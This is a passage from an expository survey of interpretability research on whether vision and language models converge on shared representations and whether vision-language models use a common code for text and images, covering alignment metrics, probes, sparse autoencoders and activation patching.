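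Suppose that in a vision model, the three nearest neighbours of a red mug's photo are photos of a blue mug, a teapot and a bowl. In a language model, the three nearest neighbours of the red mug's caption are the captions of the blue mug, the teapot and a coffee shop. The lists share two of three items, so the red mug scores 2/3. The order of the neighbours and their distances don't affect the score. For two unrelated models, the expected score with $k$ neighbours among $n$ items is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

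### From a thousand items to 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement holds in a larger collection. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, with the language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in galleries of up to 15 million items. With $k=10$, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two lists of ten neighbours went from sharing between one and two items per query on average to sharing about one item in every 12 queries. With $k=1$, agreement fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

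The score falls because the gallery becomes denser. With only 1,024 varied items, the nearest neighbour of a car photo may be the only other car, so it is nearest in both models. In a gallery with thousands of cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. Both are reasonable, but they don't match. As the gallery grows, a fixed list of ten neighbours covers a smaller region, and the score increasingly measures whether the models agree on fine detail.

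Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and their agreement stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 even in a large gallery. Gallery size alone therefore does not explain the score of 0.008 between text and image models. That score is still far above chance, and agreement relative to chance rises as the gallery grows, because chance falls even faster than agreement. This shows that the models share some structure, but models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail.

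Agreement held steady when $k$ stayed at 1% of the gallery's size, which is 150,000 neighbours in a gallery of 15 million. Two models can share many of these just by separating cars from animals and buildings, even if they arrange the cars differently. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it mostly measured agreement about broad categories.

The link with language ability was similarly limited. At $k=10$, it disappeared in a gallery of a million items, but it returned when the lists covered 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 items. When ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning, these models didn't follow the trend, and their average predicted each model's agreement with DINOv2 better than extrapolating the trend did. The trend partly continued when ability was measured in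 two ways closer to plain text prediction.

### One picture, many captions

The original data also paired each image with exactly one caption, although many captions can fit one image and many images can fit one caption. To test the effect of this pairing, Koepke and colleagues used data with up to 12 generated images per text prompt, and other data with 11 generated captions per image. Agreement fell as they added more images or captions to one side.

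Suppose the gallery gains 11 more pictures of the red mug, all with the same caption. The ten nearest neighbours of any of these pictures may now all be pictures of that mug. The text space still has only one caption for the mug, so that caption's neighbours must be captions of other things. The lists no longer match, even though neither model has changed.

This result counts against the measure more than against the hypothesis. One-to-one pairing inflates agreement compared with more realistic data, but the lower score on unpaired data may reflect only the number of items on each side. Scores stayed stable under a version of the measure that adjusted for density and grouped the images or captions that belonged together.

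Koepke and colleagues then tested whether short captions were lowering the agreement between language and vision models, since a language model can't represent details that a caption leaves out. They gave language models increasingly long descriptions of photos from the ImageNet dataset. Agreement rose with length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement among vision models.

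The size of the gap depended on the measure. CKA between language and vision models was 83–92% of the level for pairs of vision models. On a stricter measure, which tests whether two models rank all the distances between items in the same order, the figure was 51–58%. CKA is less strict because it gives most weight to the few broadest differences between items. When the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each space, the score on the stricter measure was 0.75, but it fell to 0.55 as they added finer patterns.

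They conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout and organise the details differently. But when they compared distances only between photos of the same category, the stricter measure rose to 77–85% of the vision models' level, which fits that conclusion less well. So the two kinds of model order distances quite similarly within a category, and differ most in the full ordering of distances, within and across categories.

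### An Aristotelian alternative

Alignment scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two. The first is that embeddings can be long relative to the number of items. Two sets of random embeddings will then appear related by chance, and CKA rises roughly with the ratio of numbers per embedding to items. In the data they re-examined, some models had eight times as many numbers per embedding as there were items.

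The second is the number of layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to produce a high score. Because stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, either effect could create a false trend towards convergence.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, repeat the entire analysis, and take the highest score again. Many repetitions show what scores arise by chance. If $s$ is the real score and $c$ is the level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, then for a measure with a maximum of 1 the calibrated score is

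$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.30 would fall to 0.07 if $c$ were 0.25, while a perfect score would stay at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the original 1,024 items. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. The models matched on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than one overall geometry.

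The CKA result shows that raw scores can mislead. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a more extreme case in language models. Randomly initialised networks had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612), so similar architecture alone can evidently produce a high score.

The claim about local neighbourhoods is more doubtful. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger's team used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their "local" neighbourhoods were coarse categories. On this reading, the calibrated agreement reflects the same coarse overlap and would collapse in a denser gallery. Calibration can't settle this, because it removes agreement due to chance but doesn't make the test any finer.

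In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that Gröger's team compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them, so the contrast might have nothing to do with scale. Their own global measure also ignores distances. It joins all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links two models share. After calibration, this measure still rose with the models' ability, much as neighbour agreement did.

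You and colleagues then reduced the credit for each shared link or neighbour if the models disagreed on the link's length or the neighbour's distance. Under a moderately strict rule, a mismatch of about 10% reduced the credit to 37%. The average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for the global links. Scores had to fall because the rule can only remove credit, but the trend with ability also flattened as the rule became stricter.

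It therefore seems safer to say that the models share relationships than a geometry. It is less certain that they share relationships beyond local neighbourhoods. The global measure is partly local, because the shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. It is therefore not surprising that the global and local measures nearly always rank pairs of models the same way. You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 items, which leaves Koepke's objection unanswered.

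### What the shared structure is about

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the shared structure represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog. It may also occur when they see a horse in poor light, and it always follows a certain pattern of light on the eye. The state correlates with all of these, so we can't tell from correlation alone whether it represents a dog, either a dog or a badly lit horse, or the pattern of light. Correlation also can't explain why responding to the horse counts as a mistake.

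The same problem arises in the cup example, where the image part of the robot's activations correlated with both "the cup is behind the box" and "the box is visible and the cup is not". A second network with the same correlations would have scored well on alignment without settling which of the two the robot's activations represented.

One influential view is that what a state represents depends partly on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should study what activations do in particular tasks. Their objection applies mainly to the strong claim that networks recover the structure of reality, and it doesn't refute the weaker claim that they learn similar statistical models of their data.

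### The best case for convergence

The evidence for convergence is strongest within one modality. Lu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another. The two networks had the same structure but were trained differently, and joining them lost little performance. Koepke's same-modality alignment scores also remained high in the largest galleries.

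Across modalities, the most impressive evidence comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They test what representations do to a model's output, which goes some way towards meeting Landau and Keren's demand. For each word $t$, they compute a vector

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score the word at its output, and $J_\ell$ describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer, averaged over many contexts. Adding $v_t$ to the activations at that layer pushes the model towards the word.

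They then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's word vectors into another's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so it can work only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. They fitted it on 1,446 words and tested it on words left out of the fit. In one test, they took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the image activations of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. When shown a photo of a dog, Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant".

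The effect was also specific to a location. When the researchers put two photos of the same object side by side and changed the activations for only one, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half 92% of the time, and almost never without the change. These figures cover 24 object pairs and four source models, three trained only on text. The change also shifted the model's answers about the object's visible attributes, so it did more than make one word more likely.

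Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never received text. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed some transfer in both directions. On average, a rotated word vector multiplied the odds of the right image class by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector for the class. The figure in the other direction was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, which again suggests that the agreement is mostly coarse.

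The method didn't work for vision models that learn without labels, such as DINOv2. On this measure, they aligned with language models less than a comparison with randomised layers did, even though their ordinary activations did align. The classifiers never received text, but they learned 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named, which may account for much of the agreement. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses evidence from 58 models across three modalities to make a related argument, that models converge towards the structure language imposes on experience rather than a neutral picture of reality. The paper presents this as an interpretation, not a proof.

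So the defenders have a good case that separately trained models organize broad concepts in similar ways, and that this shared structure can affect what some of them output. But they don't yet have good evidence that a text model and a vision model represent the same scene in the same detail.

### One scene, one moment

An alignment score averages over many scenes, but researchers need fine detail about a single scene to find out where a robot's network places a cup. In a test with 1,024 scenes, each scene's own neighbour list contributes at most 0.001 to the score. The score would therefore hardly change if the robot's vision network and a language model disagreed completely about the scene in which the cup goes behind the box.

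The score for that scene alone would show only whether the scene has the same neighbours in both spaces. "Cup left of the box" and "cup behind the box" might both have the same ten neighbours, all pictures of cups and boxes on tables, so a perfect score would be compatible with either position. Because the score compares the two models with each other and not with the actual scene, it could also be perfect when the models have the position wrong.

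The score also doesn't depend on what a network does next. Researchers calculate it from saved activations, and it would be the same if no later layer used them. In the cup example, the image part could align perfectly with a language model's description while the arm still followed the memory part. *Convergence Without Understanding* suggests that something like this happens in language models, whose representations agree mainly in the layers that process the input and agree most on problems where the models' reasoning fails. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike despite poorly aligned representations.

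Murphy and Brostow's experiments do test effects on output, but they insert a general vector for "elephant", so they show how a model responds to that vector, not what it represented beforehand. For the robot, a high alignment score might justify trying a readout from another model. Researchers would still have to test that readout on scenes where the cup's position varies, then patch the robot's own activations and see whether the arm moves.

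## Whether text and images share a code inside one multimodal model

Separately trained models can at most have similar representations, but a vision-language model (VLM) processes text and images with the same weights. It could therefore represent "the cup is behind the box" with the same activation pattern whether the input is a sentence or a photo. If so, researchers could train a probe on sentences, which are easy to write and label, and use it on photos. If the model uses a different pattern for each modality, the probe would fail on photos, even if the model answered questions about both correctly.

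### How an image enters a language model

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that many VLMs share with OpenVLA. An image network and an adapter convert the patches of a picture into the format of the language model's word inputs. The language model then receives patches and words as one sequence, and each layer applies the same weights to both.

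A multimodal model can process text and images with the same weights and still encode the same concept differently in each. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a layer has room to represent cups along one direction at image patches and another at words.

### The semantic hub

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for a common code in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They proposed that a language model's early layers convert every kind of input into a common representation, its middle layers work with that representation, and its last layers convert the result into words. They borrowed the idea from a theory in neuroscience that a central hub in the brain combines information from the regions for sight, hearing and other senses.

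Their basic test compares an image $x$ with its own caption $y$ and an unrelated caption $u$. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, a common representation should give

$$\mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(y)) > \mathrm{sim}(h(x), h(u)).$$

This test is easy to pass. The invented photos and captions of a cup and a door in the previous section would pass it, even though each photo was closer to the other photo than to its own caption.

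Another test uses the logit lens. At its final layer, a language model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing the activation with a vector for that word. The logit lens applies the same scoring to earlier layers. Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 Chinese passages to the language model Llama-3. Between about layers 17 and 31, its activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. They report similar behaviour in LLaVA, a VLM, whose activations for an image are often closest to words that describe it. They also found that pushing activations towards an English word changed the model's output for other kinds of input in the expected way.

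The logit lens takes a readout learned for text and applies it unchanged to images, so its success is evidence that text and images share a code for the names of things. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that it is less suitable for early layers because it relies on the final layer's word vectors.

### Drawing a picture from a word's activation

To test the early layers, Wybitul and colleagues worked backwards from words to pictures. They gave the VLM Gemma 3 4B a word such as "Jupiter", recorded its activation at one layer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The remaining direction represents what is distinctive about "Jupiter". They then started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels in 600 steps to find

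$$I^* = \arg\max_I \cos\left(r_\ell(I),\, r_\ell(w)\right).$$

Here $r_\ell(w)$ is the word's direction at layer $\ell$, and $r_\ell(I)$ is a weighted average of the image's patch activations, after subtracting those of the grey image.

A search like this can easily produce meaningless patterns that have the desired effect on only one network. To make that less likely, the researchers adjusted coarse and fine detail at the same time, and randomly shifted the image and added noise during the search. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the search, what each image showed. If GPT-5 identifies Jupiter, Gemma's direction for the word must correspond to something in how Gemma represents pictures of the planet.

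The experiment covered more than 100 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations, but almost none of the famous people or nationalities. Earlier studies had found that text and images align only in the middle or late layers.

These figures overstate how recognisable the images were, because the question told GPT-5 which category to expect. With only four seasons, for example, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Some images also contained written words describing the concept, which GPT-5 could read, and the researchers didn't count how many did. The animal results are the most convincing, because a random guess would rarely be right.

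At layers 15 and 20, recognition collapsed for nearly every category that had worked earlier. In a separate check at about the same depth, Gemma's directions for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to images of random noise than to photos of either fruit. Another VLM, InternVL 3, showed no such collapse in the researchers' tests on animals. An unrecognizable picture may mean only that the search failed, so they treat their results as a lower bound on alignment.

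The method can't show that text and images share a code for the layout of a scene. Averaging the patches discards most of the information about where things are, so the method could find a common direction for "cup" but not for "behind the box". The method also subtracts separate baselines from words and images, which removes any constant difference between them. It can therefore find early alignment even when there is a modality gap.

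### Concepts that respond to one modality

Wybitul and colleagues chose their concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of concepts from the activations themselves, without labels. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

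Here $x$ is an activation and $z$ is a much longer list of numbers. The autoencoder uses $z$ to compute $\hat x$, a reconstruction of the activation. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the entries in $z$. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few entries and leave the rest at or near zero. Each entry controls how much of one fixed direction goes into the reconstruction. Researchers label an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If these are photos of cups and sentences about cups, they call it "cup".

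Olson and colleagues applied this to LLaVA 1.5 and saw some entries respond to both images and text about the same thing, but they describe the finding as preliminary. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most concepts in joint image and text embeddings were active mainly for one modality. It proposed that the two modalities are linked by pairs of separate image and text concepts that respond to related inputs.

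Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, suspected that ordinary sparse autoencoders were missing shared concepts. They proposed an equal-energy test, in which a concept counts as shared only if its average squared activation is the same for images and text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[z_k^2\right].$$

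They also changed the autoencoder's training slightly to reward it for using the same entries for an image and its caption. To check that this wouldn't invent shared concepts, they tested both versions on artificial data in which they knew the true shared concepts. When those concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the ordinary autoencoder matched the true pattern of use with an accuracy of 0.29, and the modified one with 0.52. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82. So an ordinary autoencoder can split a concept that the two modalities share, which weakens the earlier evidence for separation.

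In six CLIP-like models, the modified autoencoder found a small set of shared concepts that accounted for all of the alignment between images and captions. Concepts specific to one modality explained the modality gap, and removing them closed the gap without harming performance. This contradicts the earlier paper's account of paired concepts.

Equal energy alone is weak evidence that a concept means the same thing in both modalities. An entry that responded to cups in photos and doors in captions could still have equal energy in both. A real concept of a cup could also have unequal energy, because photos often show cups that their captions don't mention. The extra training term helps with the first problem because it compares images with their own captions. These six models only match images to text, so the results may not apply to VLMs that answer questions.

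*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) explores the possibility that a model represents the same concept for text and images, but along different directions. If so, forcing both modalities into one autoencoder makes the reconstruction worse. The paper instead trains an autoencoder for each modality and matches their concepts afterwards. In such a model, a probe trained on text would fail on images even though the model represents the concept in both.

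Question-answering VLMs seem to have a mixture of concepts shared between text and images and concepts specific to one of them. *Through the LENS* (2026) divides their activations into components and finds that some respond strongly to both image patches and words. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to sort VLM concepts into visual, textual and multimodal ones. Neither classification shows how the model uses a concept once it is active.

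### Shared neurons, separate circuits

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons that a language model and a VLM use to solve maths problems. They gave written problems to the language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and geometry problems with pictures to the VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They defined a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, and counted it as active if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on every problem. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. Disabling the shared neurons reduced accuracy on a visual maths test to zero in three VLMs, whereas disabling the same number of random neurons reduced it much less.

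The two models have the same language backbone, which makes the overlap less surprising. The VLM's input also included the written problem and its own written reasoning, so many of the shared neurons may simply process text. A neuron that matters on every problem may be necessary for any coherent output, which would explain a score of exactly zero. A better comparison would disable neurons that are just as important for an unrelated task. The study shows that visual maths depends on parts also used for written maths, but it doesn't show that the model represents a picture of a triangle and a description of it with the same code.

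In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared text and images more directly, within the same model. They wrote five tasks in matching text and image versions: counting objects, simple arithmetic, naming the colour of an object at a given position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. The two versions had the same question and differed only in whether the data before it was text or an image.

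For each task and modality, they estimated how much each component of the model affected the answer. They then identified a circuit, the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance when they replaced every other component's activation with its activation from a prompt with a different answer. They measured the overlap between the text and image circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either, and adjusted the result so that random circuits would score zero.

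Across three VLMs, the average overlap was only 18%. It was close to zero at the positions that held the image or text data and 38% at the last position, where the model produces its answer. At the question, it was 12%, even though the question was worded identically with images and with text.

Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts of the text and image circuits. In the text task, for example, they kept the image circuit's components for the question and the text circuit's components elsewhere. Performance hardly changed when they swapped the components for the question or the answer, but it fell sharply when they swapped those that processed the data.

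The researchers swapped lists of components rather than activations. They showed that the components that handle a question about an image can also handle the same question about a text, but they didn't test whether a picture of three bananas produces the same activation as the words "three bananas".

Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activations grew more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, apparently too late to help with the rest of the prompt. Copying the later image activations back into earlier layers reduced the accuracy gap between text and images by about a third on average, so the later format is more useful to the language model, at least on these tasks.

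But *Process then Retrieve* (2026) improved results by moving image activations the other way, from early layers into later ones. In PaliGemma2-10B, this raised the output score by about 3.5, while doing the same with text activations lowered it by 16.7. Image activations in that model seem usable from the start, perhaps because the image network has already done much of the processing. The layer at which images become usable may therefore differ between models, and a usable image activation need not share a code with text.

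### Whether learning to see changes how a model reads

If text and images thoroughly share a code, a model that has learned to recognise rectangles in pictures should also be better at recognising a rectangle from the coordinates of its sides. Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested this in *A Failure of Imagination* with short computer programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums one line at a time. They shuffled the lines, so that the sides of a shape could be far apart in the program, and asked models to count each kind of shape.

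Two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, did well when they saw the finished drawing but far worse when they received only the program. In that case they did no better than the corresponding language models without vision training. Linear probes recovered the number of rectangles or trapeziums about equally well from the VLMs and the language models. Singh and colleagues also fitted probes that matched each program's activations to an embedding of its drawing from DINOv2, a model trained only on images. Vision training again made little difference, although all the trained models beat randomly initialised ones.

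The researchers then trained a VLM to produce, from the program alone, the activations it would have had on seeing the drawing. It then counted more accurately, even on drawings more complex than those in this extra training. So a VLM can learn to use image-like activations when it reads, but its ordinary training had not taught it to.

This is good evidence against one strong form of sharing, in which reading about a scene produces the same representation as seeing it. It doesn't count against a shared code for "cup" or "elephant", because working out a shape from scattered coordinates is much harder than recognising a familiar word. The probes also averaged activations over the whole program, so they may have missed information about individual shapes.

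### Carrying a probe across

The most useful test for a world model uses a state that can change while the objects stay the same, such as the cup's position. Researchers would write descriptions of many scenes, train a probe to recover the position from the text activations, and apply it without further training to the activations from photos of similar scenes. For comparison, they would train a second probe on the photo activations. If the second probe scored 95% on the photos and the text probe did no better than chance on them, the photo activations would encode the position in a way the text probe could not decode.

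A constant difference between text and image activations could make a good probe score badly, as a poorly placed cut-off did in the Sudoku experiments. Subtracting each modality's average activation would correct for this without labels, and it would be best to report scores with and without the correction.

A successful transfer would show only that position can be decoded in the same way from text and images. Researchers could test whether the model uses this shared code by patching activations from a text run into an image run. Suppose the text puts a cup on the left and a plate on the right, and the photo shows the reverse. If the model uses the shared code, the patch should make it answer questions about the photo as though the cup were on the left.

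No single word corresponds to an image patch, so a natural place to copy an activation from the text run into the image run is a position both prompts share, such as the end of the question. By then, however, the activation may contain only the answer "left", and copying it would change the output even if the model represented the scene quite differently in the two modalities. Asking a different question in each run would help. If the text run asks where the cup is and the image run asks which object is on the right, the image run would output "left" if only the answer was copied and "plate" if the scene was copied.

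The studies above each carried out part of this test or something close to it:

| Study | Variable | What the researchers carried between modalities |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Words that describe an image | Word vectors, used to read image activations |
| Wybitul and colleagues | Over 100 concepts, such as animals and seasons | A word's direction, used to create an image |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Answers to five tasks, including counting and position | Lists of components |
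| Cui and colleagues | Performance on maths problems | Lists of neurons, compared between two models |
| Singh and colleagues | Numbers of rectangles and trapeziums | No probe; the count probes used text only |

None of these studies trained a probe for an object's position in one modality, applied it unchanged to the other, and then patched between the two. Murphy and Brostow ran a similar causal test, moving the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model into the image activations of Qwen3-VL, but they tested an object's identity, not its position. The evidence for a common code is therefore much stronger for what is in a scene than for how the scene is arranged.

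### A direction that seemed to do nothing

A failed cross-modal test can be just as misleading as a successful one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, nearly missed an effect in Chameleon, a model that converts each image into 1,024 tokens from the same vocabulary as its words. They wanted to know whether multimodal models use visual representations when they solve spatial problems in text. For this they took the average text activation $\mu_{\text{text}}$ and the average image activation $\mu_{\text{image}}$, computed the direction between them, and removed it from each activation $h$ as the model worked:

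$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}\rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

In the smaller Chameleon, the researchers computed $v$ from the table that lists a starting vector for every text and image token. Removing $v$ at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task that involves following written directions and raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task. In the larger Chameleon, which has 30 billion weights, the same method had no effect, and a direction built from sequences of random image tokens had none either. The researchers tried 19 combinations of layers and edit strengths without finding an effect. These results alone would have suggested that the larger model didn't use any such direction.

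They then rebuilt the direction from 50 real photos, which they passed through Chameleon's image tokenizer and placed in full sequences with text. Removing the new direction in the middle layers cut accuracy on the navigation task from 57.6% to 24.0%, while accuracy on the logic task barely moved, from 55.6% to 55.2%. The new direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the one from the table and 0.56 with the one from random tokens, so the earlier experiments had removed the wrong direction.

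In the navigation task, the model has to judge whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point, so guessing should be right about half the time. A model that had only lost track of the route should score near 50%, not the 24% it scored after the edit. The edit probably also disturbed how the model answered this kind of question, which weakens the new result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the model builds anything like an image of the scene.

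Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that multimodal training reshapes how models reason about text can be reconciled with Singh and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5, which both teams studied. When Zhang and colleagues took a direction from Qwen2.5-VL and removed it from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, performance still fell 18.5 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task, so the language model was already relying on something similar before any vision training.

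## When a model encodes the right state and gives a different answer

A VLM can answer a question about a picture from what the picture shows or from what is usually true. The two normally agree, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one the model used. Researchers therefore edit pictures to contradict what is usually true, for example by making a banana blue. When asked for the banana's colour, a VLM sometimes answers "yellow".

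Either the model failed to register the blue, or it registered the blue and gave its usual answer anyway. The robot in the cup example had a fault like the second, because one part of its activations encoded the cup's position correctly while the arm followed another part. Several recent studies claim to have found the same fault in VLMs, and they show that the right answer can often be decoded from the model's activations when it gives a wrong one. Showing that the model had the answer in any stronger sense is harder, and part of the apparent gap can come from how researchers score the answers.

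### A blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. To measure how strongly a model encoded the change, they ran it on the edited picture and on an ordinary one, and computed the distance between the two activations at the same layer:

$$\lVert h_{\text{edited}} - h_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert_2.$$

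This distance was not clearly smaller for wrong answers, as it should have been if the models answered "yellow" because they hadn't registered the blue. Depending on the model, the average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for wrong ones. Across the seven smaller models, the distance predicted whether an individual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance.

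The distance is a crude measure because it includes every difference between the activations, not just colour. The researchers also trained linear probes to detect colour. The probes' AUC was already above 0.86 a tenth of the way through each model, and above 0.99 by the middle. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether the model went on to answer correctly or not.

Across the seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the gap between a model's final scores for the two answers, such as "blue" and "yellow", but only 0.198 with the encoding distance. But the first correlation nearly restates the result. An answer counted as correct when "blue" had a higher final score than "yellow", so models with larger gaps in favour of "blue" will nearly always have higher success rates. The correlation doesn't explain why some models have larger gaps.

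They also used activation patching at one layer. Replacing all the activations from the edited picture with those from the ordinary picture changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the habitual one. Replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%, and replacing only the final position at most 1%. So at that layer, the colour information the answer depends on is mostly at the image positions.

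However, the patch only replaced the activations for a blue banana with those for a yellow one, so afterwards the image activations and the habit both favoured "yellow". This shows that correct answers depend on the image activations, but not that habit overrode those activations when the model was wrong. A better test would use cases the model got wrong and strengthen the encoded colour. The closest experiment to this pushed early activations towards those typical of edited pictures. It raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2.

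The starting figure of 83.6% is hard to reconcile with the main analysis, in which InternVL2 favoured the visible colour in only 58% of the 493 pictures. The later experiment used 293 of them, so if both figures came from the same scoring method, the model must have been right on only about 20% of the other 200. More likely, the two experiments scored answers differently. Some of the 212 "failures" in the main analysis may then have been pictures that InternVL2 would have described correctly, which would help explain why their encodings looked normal.

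### A three-legged ostrich

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied a similar conflict with counts. One edited picture shows an ostrich with three legs, and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" Across 197 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right count for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only six of the edited ones.

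At every layer, they trained a separate nonlinear probe to predict the count from the activation at the last position of the prompt. For cases in which the model gave the familiar count, they then looked for a middle layer where the probe gave the true count a probability above 50%, considering only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new data. They found such a layer, before the familiar count replaced the true one, in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model.

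So the true count was decodable in roughly half of these failures. In the rest, the model may not have detected the extra leg, or the probe may have missed it. The criterion is also fairly easy to meet, because decoding the count from a single layer was enough and a nonlinear probe can do some of the computation itself.

To find out whether the decoded count affects the answer, Zhou and colleagues compared two changes for each pair of pictures:

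$$u = s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad M = t_{\text{edited}} - t_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

Let $s$ be the probe's score for the true count of the edited picture minus its score for the familiar count, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's output. If the model answers from the information that the probe reads, pairs with a larger $s$ should also have a larger $t$. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model, an increase of one standard deviation in $s$ went with an increase of only 0.12 in $t$. In layers 24 to 35, the increase was 0.88.

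They then copied the activation at the last position from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time. The copy barely affected the output through the middle layers. At layer 27 its effect on $t$ rose from 0.067 to 0.223, almost entirely because of that layer's attention step, and at the final layer it was 0.301. Copying the final activation reproduces the edited picture's output, so 0.301 is the full effect of the edited picture, and the extra leg therefore had little effect on the model's preference. The middle layers are more informative, because the count was often decodable there but copying the activation changed little.

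One explanation is that the network holds several copies of the count. The last position may contain a decodable copy by the middle layers, while later attention steps bring in more information from the image positions. Replacing the early copy would then have little effect, because the later layers would still receive information from the original image. This also fits the banana study, where patching the final position had almost no effect but patching the image positions changed most answers.

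Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss this kind of fault. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in steps, until no outlines were recognisable. On one benchmark, about half of the models' answers never changed, and more than 90% of those answers were correct.

### Two readouts of one activation

Information that a probe finds in a middle layer may be lost before the output. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing two readouts of the same final activation. It asked VLMs to count the complete repetitions of an action, such as an exercise, in videos that contained between one and 20. One readout was the model's answer. The other was a linear probe, trained on 1,000 labelled clips, that read the activation from which the model produces the first token of its answer.

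| Clips | Model | Average error of the answer | Average error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, all counts | Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Real, all counts | Qwen3-VL | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Real, 14 to 20 repetitions | Cosmos-Reason2 | 6.35 | 2.75 |
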